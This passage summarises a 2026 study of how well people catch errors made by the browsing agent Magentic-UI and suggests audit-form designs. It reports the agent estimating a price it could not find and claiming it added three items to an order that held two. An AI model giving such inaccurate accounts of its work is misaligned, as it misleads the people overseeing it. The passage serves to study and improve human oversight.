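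*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants. In the first, participants asked the agent to compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed. In its account of another task, the agent wrote that it had added three items to a food order. The order contained only two, but the participant read the account and believed it.

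In the second study, people saw a finished answer with one of three summaries. When the answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable, and a sensible plan could easily mislead an auditor in the same way.

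In the third study, an interface built around the checklist helped people who found an error find it faster, in an average of 230 seconds compared with 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with 37 of 48 judgments correct, compared with 35. People who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed, since the checklist showed one whenever the agent itself reported a requirement complete.

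An audit form with a row for each planned step could mislead in the same way if the agent, or a model reading the agent's summary, ticks the rows. It would be safer to leave each row blank until the auditor enters the log line that supports it. The auditor could also start with the requirements and read the plan afterwards. On the pump project, the auditor would first look for a log entry showing that the alarm still works, and would learn that none exists before reading a plan that looks sensible.
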